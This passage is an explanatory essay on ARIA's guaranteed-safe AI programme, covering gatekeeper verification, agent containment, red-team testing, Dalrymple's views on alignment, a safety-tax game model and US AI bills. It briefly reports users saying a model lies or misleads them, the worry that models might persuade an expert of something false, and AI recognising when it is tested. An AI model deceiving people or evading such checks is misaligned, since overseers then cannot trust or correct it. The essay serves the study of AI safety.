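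The open availability of capable models weakens the original plan because a gatekeeper only restrains an AI that runs behind it. If a company lets customers use its model only through a gatekeeper that blocks dangerous biological designs, a customer who wants such a design can download another capable model and run it without a gatekeeper. The company's precautions still prevent accidents with its own AI, but they do little to stop deliberate misuse of other models.

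### Tools and cybersecurity

Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, took over as director. In her May 2026 thesis, she writes that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient, chiefly by giving people ways to verify what AI produces. Ammann argues that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that nobody can check it that fast.

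Most of the work therefore goes into an open-source toolkit. Ammann wants one language that can describe software, moving machines, random events and neural networks, so that engineers can combine models from different fields. She compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases. The main users would be AI agents. Each would work on its own copy of a project, and the software would record failed attempts as well as successful ones. A small team of people would steer the agents and review the most important decisions.

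The toolkit also has to help people trust proofs they did not produce. If a company shows a regulator a proof about a medical device, the regulator needs a reason to believe that the proof applies to the device on sale. The company may also want to keep its design secret. Ammann suggests that cryptography might let an outsider check such a proof without seeing the sensitive details, though she says existing methods need more work.

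Parts of the 2024 design remain. Specifications can still limit how much an AI raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. A controller with a monitor and a backup used to be the programme's central demonstration, but the thesis now lists it as one of many applications that someone might build with the programme's tools. Others include verified operating systems, climate models and planning tools that leave the final decision to people.

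Cybersecurity comes first because AI is making attacks easier, researchers get results faster there than in physical industries, and the work avoids most of the difficulty of modelling people and living things. In May 2026 ARIA invited "Blue Teams" to build important software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, and a "Red Team" to attack what they built. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each Blue Team and £2 million to £3 million for the Red Team.

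The teams work in eight-week cycles, and the Red Team tests each verified system. This is a good way to run such a programme because an attack can expose false assumptions in a proof, as happened with Wi-Fi encryption.

ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes the call as worth £20 million, but ARIA backed eight projects with £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has kept the call open for more Blue Teams, and Innovate UK Business Connect gave the next deadline as 31 October 2026. The projects are too new to have shown whether AI can make proofs practical for software of the size they target.

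The work on containing AI agents is closest to the original idea, since a gatekeeper depends on containment. A proof of containment could show that an agent has no access to a company's payment system, but not that the agent's advice about a new drug is safe.

### A design that nobody has tested

ARIA changed course before anyone had combined a powerful AI, a detailed world model, a safety specification and a verifier to control a real physical system. The episode therefore provides almost no evidence about whether such a system would be safe. Nobody found a false proof, saw a verified controller cause an accident, or ran one successfully. Dalrymple's hypotheses that people can model the world well enough, and that a short list of prohibitions can prevent catastrophe, are as uncertain as they were in 2022.

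The programme's history is more informative about timing. Dalrymple's 2022 plan depended on verification working soon enough for a powerful coalition to choose it over other approaches. Four years later, Ammann does not expect such an agreement in time, and AI has advanced faster than the plan for demonstrating a verified alternative. A safety method that requires years of modelling before its first full test may arrive too late even if it would have worked.

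ARIA gave speed and the spread of open models as its reasons for moving the programme towards software. It did not report that the physical projects had proved impossible. Critics could read the move as a concession, because Hatfield-Dodds had argued that formal verification suits software much better than biology or general AI. But Ammann still wants to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices, and is considering another call for applications in 2027.

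### Dalrymple's change of view

Dalrymple also became less worried about the danger that had led him to design the gatekeeper. In the dialogue *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he says current language models are probably "in the right basin", by which he means that if they reflect on their values and help build their successors, the results will probably converge on good values. He still puts the risk at 5–8 percent, which he calls unacceptable.

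Dalrymple has changed his mind before. Around 2012 he was not worried about AI, because he thought advanced minds would naturally be drawn towards something worth valuing. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Dalrymple concluded that an AI could develop dangerous strategic skill without any wisdom.

He is optimistic again mainly because language models learn from a vast amount of human writing before anyone trains them to pursue goals. He accepts that good values are complicated, and that a network trained from scratch by rewards alone would almost never find them. But human writing contains the necessary information, mixed with a lot of rubbish, and he thinks models have extracted from it a fairly good understanding of what it means to be good. Later training only has to point them towards that understanding.

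A second reason comes from AI systems that help train other AI systems. Since 2024, models have produced much better training data for their successors, which Dalrymple regards as an early form of self-improvement. He thinks Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied heavily on feedback from AI, came closer to robustly good values than OpenAI's o3, whose training relied more on human management and automatically checked answers. The comparison is weak evidence because the two models came from different companies and differed in many other ways.

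These reasons rest on a philosophical theory that good values do not depend on human nature. Dalrymple believes that minds in different possible worlds, able to simulate one another but never meet, have reason to settle on a shared way of behaving. This behavior would have to benefit all of them, since they cannot threaten each other, and be simple enough for each to work out alone. He expects a sufficiently reflective AI to work it out too. A reader of the dialogue called the theory "only a promissory note", because Dalrymple had not shown that such a coalition is well defined, that it would be good for people in the near future, or that current AI is on course to join it.

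Readers who share his factual beliefs might still reject his idea of a good outcome. He does not want recognisably human systems to keep control of the distant future, and thinks people would agree with him after enough reflection.

He also spoke strongly for international governance at the Bletchley summit in 2023, but now sees little hope for it, because governments have lost interest and China's chip industry and open models make it hard to stop powerful AI from spreading. He thinks a pause would have been wise in 2023 but would be dangerous now, when dangerous abilities are nearly available to everyone. He would rather have well-intentioned AI quickly rewrite the world's critical software with proofs.

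This changes the purpose of verification. The gatekeeper was meant to defend against an AI that might be hostile. Dalrymple now suggests trusting AI agents to "have their heart in the right place" but not trusting them to avoid mistakes, and using proofs to remove the remaining errors and deceptions.

### Would the evidence survive a new kind of AI?

Vals objected that many people report Claude Opus 4.5 regularly lying to them or misleading them, which suggests it is not in the basin yet. Dalrymple distinguishes being in a basin from having reached the bottom, and understanding goodness from acting on it reliably, even under attack. These distinctions are fair, but they make his claim hard to test. If a model can lie while in the basin, observers need some other sign that would count against his claim.

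Dalrymple also cites "non-transferable" evidence from investigating models directly, which others cannot examine. One critic believes he formed his view mainly through thousands of hours of conversation with models. In the critic's view, either Dalrymple is right and the hardest part of alignment is nearly solved, or models have convinced an expert of something false, which would be a bad sign. Another commenter thought this too stark, because friendly conversations may be some evidence of good values and Dalrymple may be reading too much into them. The critic also noted that Dalrymple recommends keeping some safety researchers away from the models, presumably to keep their judgement independent.

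The most serious doubt is whether the behaviour of current AI would persist through a change of paradigm. One commenter could not see how anyone could gather enough evidence that it would. Another compared the problem to evolution producing a simple brain that looked well aligned, then adding the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning. A new kind of AI might think in new concepts and so have new ways to satisfy its training without doing what people wanted. This is close to Soares's sharp left turn, and conversations with today's models cannot rule it out.

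Dalrymple's own argument implies a similar limit. He calls it crucial that today's leading models absorbed human literature before they began to optimize for goals. He contrasts them with AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which he describes as a cold and amoral optimizer because it learned board games from scratch by playing against itself. If future developers find that AI learns faster with little human text and much more trial and error, his main reason for optimism will not apply to the systems they build.

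## Could a provably safe system compete with an unconstrained one?

A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI behind it. Suppose one company lets its AI act only when the action is proved safe, and a rival sells an AI that works faster and takes on jobs the first AI refuses. Customers will tend to choose the rival, and proofs will then cover a shrinking share of what AI does. Dalrymple argued in 2024 that a system's safety doesn't matter if people will not accept the system in place of riskier ones.

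A safety tax is the extra cost or lost performance that comes with a safety measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a high tax gives developers an incentive to skip the measure. A design could therefore remain safe as capabilities grow and still fail because few developers use it.

### Where the cost comes from

Developers have to build the world model and write the specification before the AI brings in any revenue. Kolly and Segerie list a "high alignment tax" among their main criticisms of Dalrymple's 2022 plan. They think the major AI companies would have to agree to stop building larger models for at least a year, or longer if the simulated world needed a lot of computing power. The plan also needs AI close to human level to help write the world model, so the pause would come when a company had the most to gain by breaking it.

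The gate also slows the AI down. Suppose the robot arm's gripper is 50 centimetres from the forbidden zone, and its owner wants it within a millimetre of the zone's edge. An unconstrained controller could cover the distance in one move. With a 10 percent margin, the verifier approves a first move of at most about 45.5 centimetres. If the arm moves accurately, 4.5 centimetres remain after the first move, 0.4 after the second and 0.04 after the third, so the job takes three moves. With a 20 percent margin it takes four.

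Each move also has to wait for its check. The arm's check is a single multiplication, but EasyProver had up to half an hour to prove each statement about ordinary Rust programs. A delay that long would be acceptable when designing a chip, but not when controlling an electricity grid.

Some harmless actions never pass the gatekeeper. The infra-Bayesian bandit experiment showed how much such caution can reduce performance. Where nobody can write a specification, as with most advice to people, a strict gatekeeper allows nothing, so the system is useless for that task.

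AI is already making it easier to write models and find proofs. But refused actions and impossible specifications could become a bigger disadvantage, because many of a more capable AI's best ideas will involve things the world model doesn't describe.

ARIA's programme was supposed to test how much of a disadvantage provable safety is. Dalrymple planned to train a controller for an important complex system, at least in simulation, with a verified limit on the controller's chance of failure. He wanted it to beat uncertified controllers on performance and resilience. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme, so the comparison never took place.

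Verified software provides only part of the evidence needed to answer this question. The drop in effort from seL4 to xv6 shows that proofs are becoming easier to produce, but it doesn't measure how much value is lost when a gatekeeper refuses useful actions.

### How much value a safe design must keep

Dalrymple does not think a safe design has to match unconstrained AI. In his 2024 thesis, he suggests that rivals could agree to use only safe designs for a time if that period were shorter than 15 years and the designs delivered more than 5 percent of unconstrained AI's potential value during it. By the end of the period, safe systems would have built up enough defences for people to use superhuman AI agents freely.

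He supports this with a simple model from game theory. Two players each choose a safe design or mainstream AI, and one of them wins the race to build powerful AI. The model makes these assumptions:

- Mainstream AI has a 50 percent chance of causing an accident that destroys all value, and a safe design has a 0.6 percent chance.
- A player with a safe design has only a 5 percent chance of beating a rival with mainstream AI.
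- A player who loses to mainstream AI keeps 10 percent of the value if there is no accident.
- Value a year from now is worth about 5 percent less than value today.

For the outcome he labels "Reality after a successful programme", Dalrymple assumes that safe designs deliver 16.9 percent of the value for ten years and all of it afterwards. About 59 percent of the total discounted value comes after the tenth year, so a safe design is worth

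0.169 × 0.41 + 0.59 ≈ 0.66,

where 1 is the value of winning with mainstream AI and having no accident. The table shows what a player can expect on average.

| Player's choice | Rival chooses a safe design | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by copying the other. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 0.66 and racing only 0.51. If the rival races, holding back is worth almost nothing. On these figures, a player should choose the safe design only if the rival is at least 57 percent likely to do the same.

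The result depends heavily on the 50 percent chance of an accident, which Dalrymple chose as the least confident estimate. If that chance is below about 34 percent and nothing else changes, mainstream AI is the better choice whatever the rival does. Dalrymple has since put the risk from AI at 5–8 percent. That may not be quite the same quantity, but at 8 percent the model becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each player would get 0.66 if both held back and 0.51 if both raced, yet each has a reason to race. If the players were more patient and discounted the future by only 1 percent a year, each would do best to hold back at any accident risk above about 9 percent, as long as the rival did too.

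The two conditions together also leave little margin. If a safe design delivers 5 percent of the value for 15 years, racing already comes out slightly ahead in the model, by 0.50 to 0.48.

One reader of the thesis called the 5 percent condition a "95% safety tax" and doubted that anyone would accept it without worldwide enforcement. In Dalrymple's plan the loss lasts only 10 or 15 years, but that is a long time for a company whose investors want returns sooner. The model also treats the share of value as fixed. If unconstrained AI kept finding new kinds of work while the world model stayed the same, the share would fall every year.

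### Why the cost might fall

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers can spread the cost of a guarantee over many AI systems. Developers can reuse a specification and a verification method, but they have to repeat thorough testing for each new system, which tempts them to skimp on it. Suppose the model and specification for a power grid cost £100 million and verifying each new controller costs £1 million, while thorough testing costs £10 million per controller. Verification is then cheaper in total once there are at least twelve controllers.

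A gatekeeper that checks each action saves the most work, because engineers can use a better planner with the same gatekeeper without a new proof about the planner. A safe system can therefore also benefit from general progress in AI. But this saves work only on jobs that the existing world model covers. A model of the power grid can't help design medicines, and even the grid model will become outdated if an AI changes how people use electricity.

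Another worry is that dividing an AI into separate parts must make it weaker. In his 2022 plan, Dalrymple responded with the example of MuZero, which uses a separate world model to plan its moves. He thought it could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go. The example shows that one large general network isn't always best. However, MuZero's world model wasn't built for people to read, and Kolly and Segerie point out that MuZero plays Stratego poorly, a board game in which players can't see what their opponent's pieces are. Real businesses also have to make decisions while some information is hidden from them.

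General models have mostly done better since then, at least in theorem proving, where EasyProver outperformed earlier specialised systems. This is less of a problem for a gatekeeper than for a design that replaces the network entirely, because a gatekeeper can use the best general model available as its planner.

In some markets a guarantee could be an advantage. Dalrymple expects safeguards to open up work where reliability is essential, which he contrasts with entertainment, media, advertising and sales. If a grid operator refuses to use AI it cannot trust, a verified controller only has to beat the operator's existing methods. The argument applies to a limited range of work, though. For early applications, Dalrymple wanted problems with well-understood science, predictable behaviour and an existing method to compare against. These are sensible places to begin, but they exclude much of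 what people hope superhuman AI will do.

Certificates could also help rivals trust each other. Dalrymple and colleagues compare them to the inspections that made several nuclear treaties possible. If two countries agree on a specification, each can check the other's proof without trusting whoever produced it. Cryptography may let them do this without revealing the details, though this would take substantial computing power. In Dalrymple's game, such checks would make each player more confident that the other was holding back.

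However, a certificate covers only the system it describes. A country could show its rival a valid proof for one AI and secretly run another in a different data centre. To rule that out, inspectors would need to know where all the powerful chips were and what they were running, or the chips would have to be built to block unapproved work.

### Machine learning and the robot factory

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified software can compete for the most valuable work. He is happy to use it wherever it performs better, but doubts that it will beat machine learning "at the things machine learning is best at". Learned systems will therefore still do some of the work, and people will still have to deal with their risks.

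This objection is strong against Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace neural networks with ordinary code, because nobody has written an explicit program that recognises faces or holds a conversation as well as a neural network does. The objection is weaker against a gatekeeper, which leaves the network in place, but the gatekeeper still needs an explicit specification for whatever the network does.

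A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post found it "quite implausible" that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory with Dalrymple's approach, and considered this about the least that a useful AI should be able to do. The commenter also asked how the plan would handle household robots, software that people run on their own computers, and AI-designed products. Even if the technical parts worked, the commenter doubted that the plan's supporters could persuade governments and companies to accept the added burden of provable safety.

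Another reader asked whether formally verified computers would cost about as much as ordinary ones. If the proof had to show that every computer in the factory was free of unknown flaws, the cost could far exceed Dalrymple's estimate for the whole world model, which was less than the cost of the Large Hadron Collider. A later comment suggested a cheaper approach, in which the verifier shows only that the action under consideration is very unlikely to exploit a flaw. This is easier than proving that no flaw exists.

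That helps with the factory floor, where much of the safety problem resembles the robot arm's. Engineers can keep people out of certain areas, limit machine speeds, and require a minimum distance between workers and moving machines. A proof about such rules seems achievable, and it need not reduce production much.

The robots that leave the factory are harder to guarantee safe, because whether they do harm depends on their software, their buyers and the places they go. A full guarantee would need a model of far more than the factory. Also, if an AI redesigned the production line every week, engineers would have to update and audit the world model every week, while a competitor could adopt each new design at once. The commenter's objection is therefore convincing for a factory that an AI constantly redesigns, but less so for one that makes a familiar product by a stable method.

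### Could the law remove the disadvantage?

If no developer could sell advanced AI without a safety guarantee, careful developers would not lose customers to careless ones. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to have to show that a system is safe once it passes some threshold of risk or capability, and compare this with the strict certification of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices.

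In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compares his proposed ban on human-level general AI without quantitative safety bounds to the rules for selling medicines.

The comparison supports a weaker rule than the talk's title implies, because figures for side effects come from trials rather than proofs. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, researchers can be 95 percent confident that it affects fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. That inference requires future patients to resemble those in the trial. The equivalent assumption fails for an AI that enters new situations or recognises when it is being tested. A law that required only a risk figure could therefore be satisfied by the kind of testing that guaranteed safe AI is meant to improve on. To prevent this, the law would also have to specify which assumptions a developer may make and let a regulator challenge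 them.

No such rule is law in the United States. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models. These laws make it easier to see what developers are doing, but a developer can publish a safety framework without proving any limit on harm.

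Congress has several proposals but has not passed any. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

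Stronger proposals followed. In November, three House members announced a plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the same members' draft SAFE AI Act with two other proposals. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

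| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted | Transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
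| Tegmark's rule | Suggested in a talk | Quantitative safety bounds for human-level general AI |

The MONITOR Act is the closest in form to Tegmark's rule, because a developer would need permission before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues say the Act would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already operates. Unlike Tegmark's rule, the Act relies on evaluations, which can find dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains. A regulator that can refuse approval could later demand quantitative bounds, at least for uses where they can be calculated, such as power grids.

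The SAFE AI Act's possible limits on capability growth would slow the development of unconstrained systems and give verification methods time to catch up, even if nobody could yet prove those systems safe. The limits would help most if developers used that time to build world models and specifications, but the limits alone would give them no reason to do so.

A national law would also leave foreign developers free to sell unconstrained AI elsewhere, and anyone could keep using models they had already downloaded. Dalrymple's game would then continue between countries, which have no common regulator, and ARIA has concluded that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. A national rule could still work well for power stations, hospitals and aircraft within the country, because a government can inspect them and forbid their operators to use unverified AI, wherever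 it comes from.
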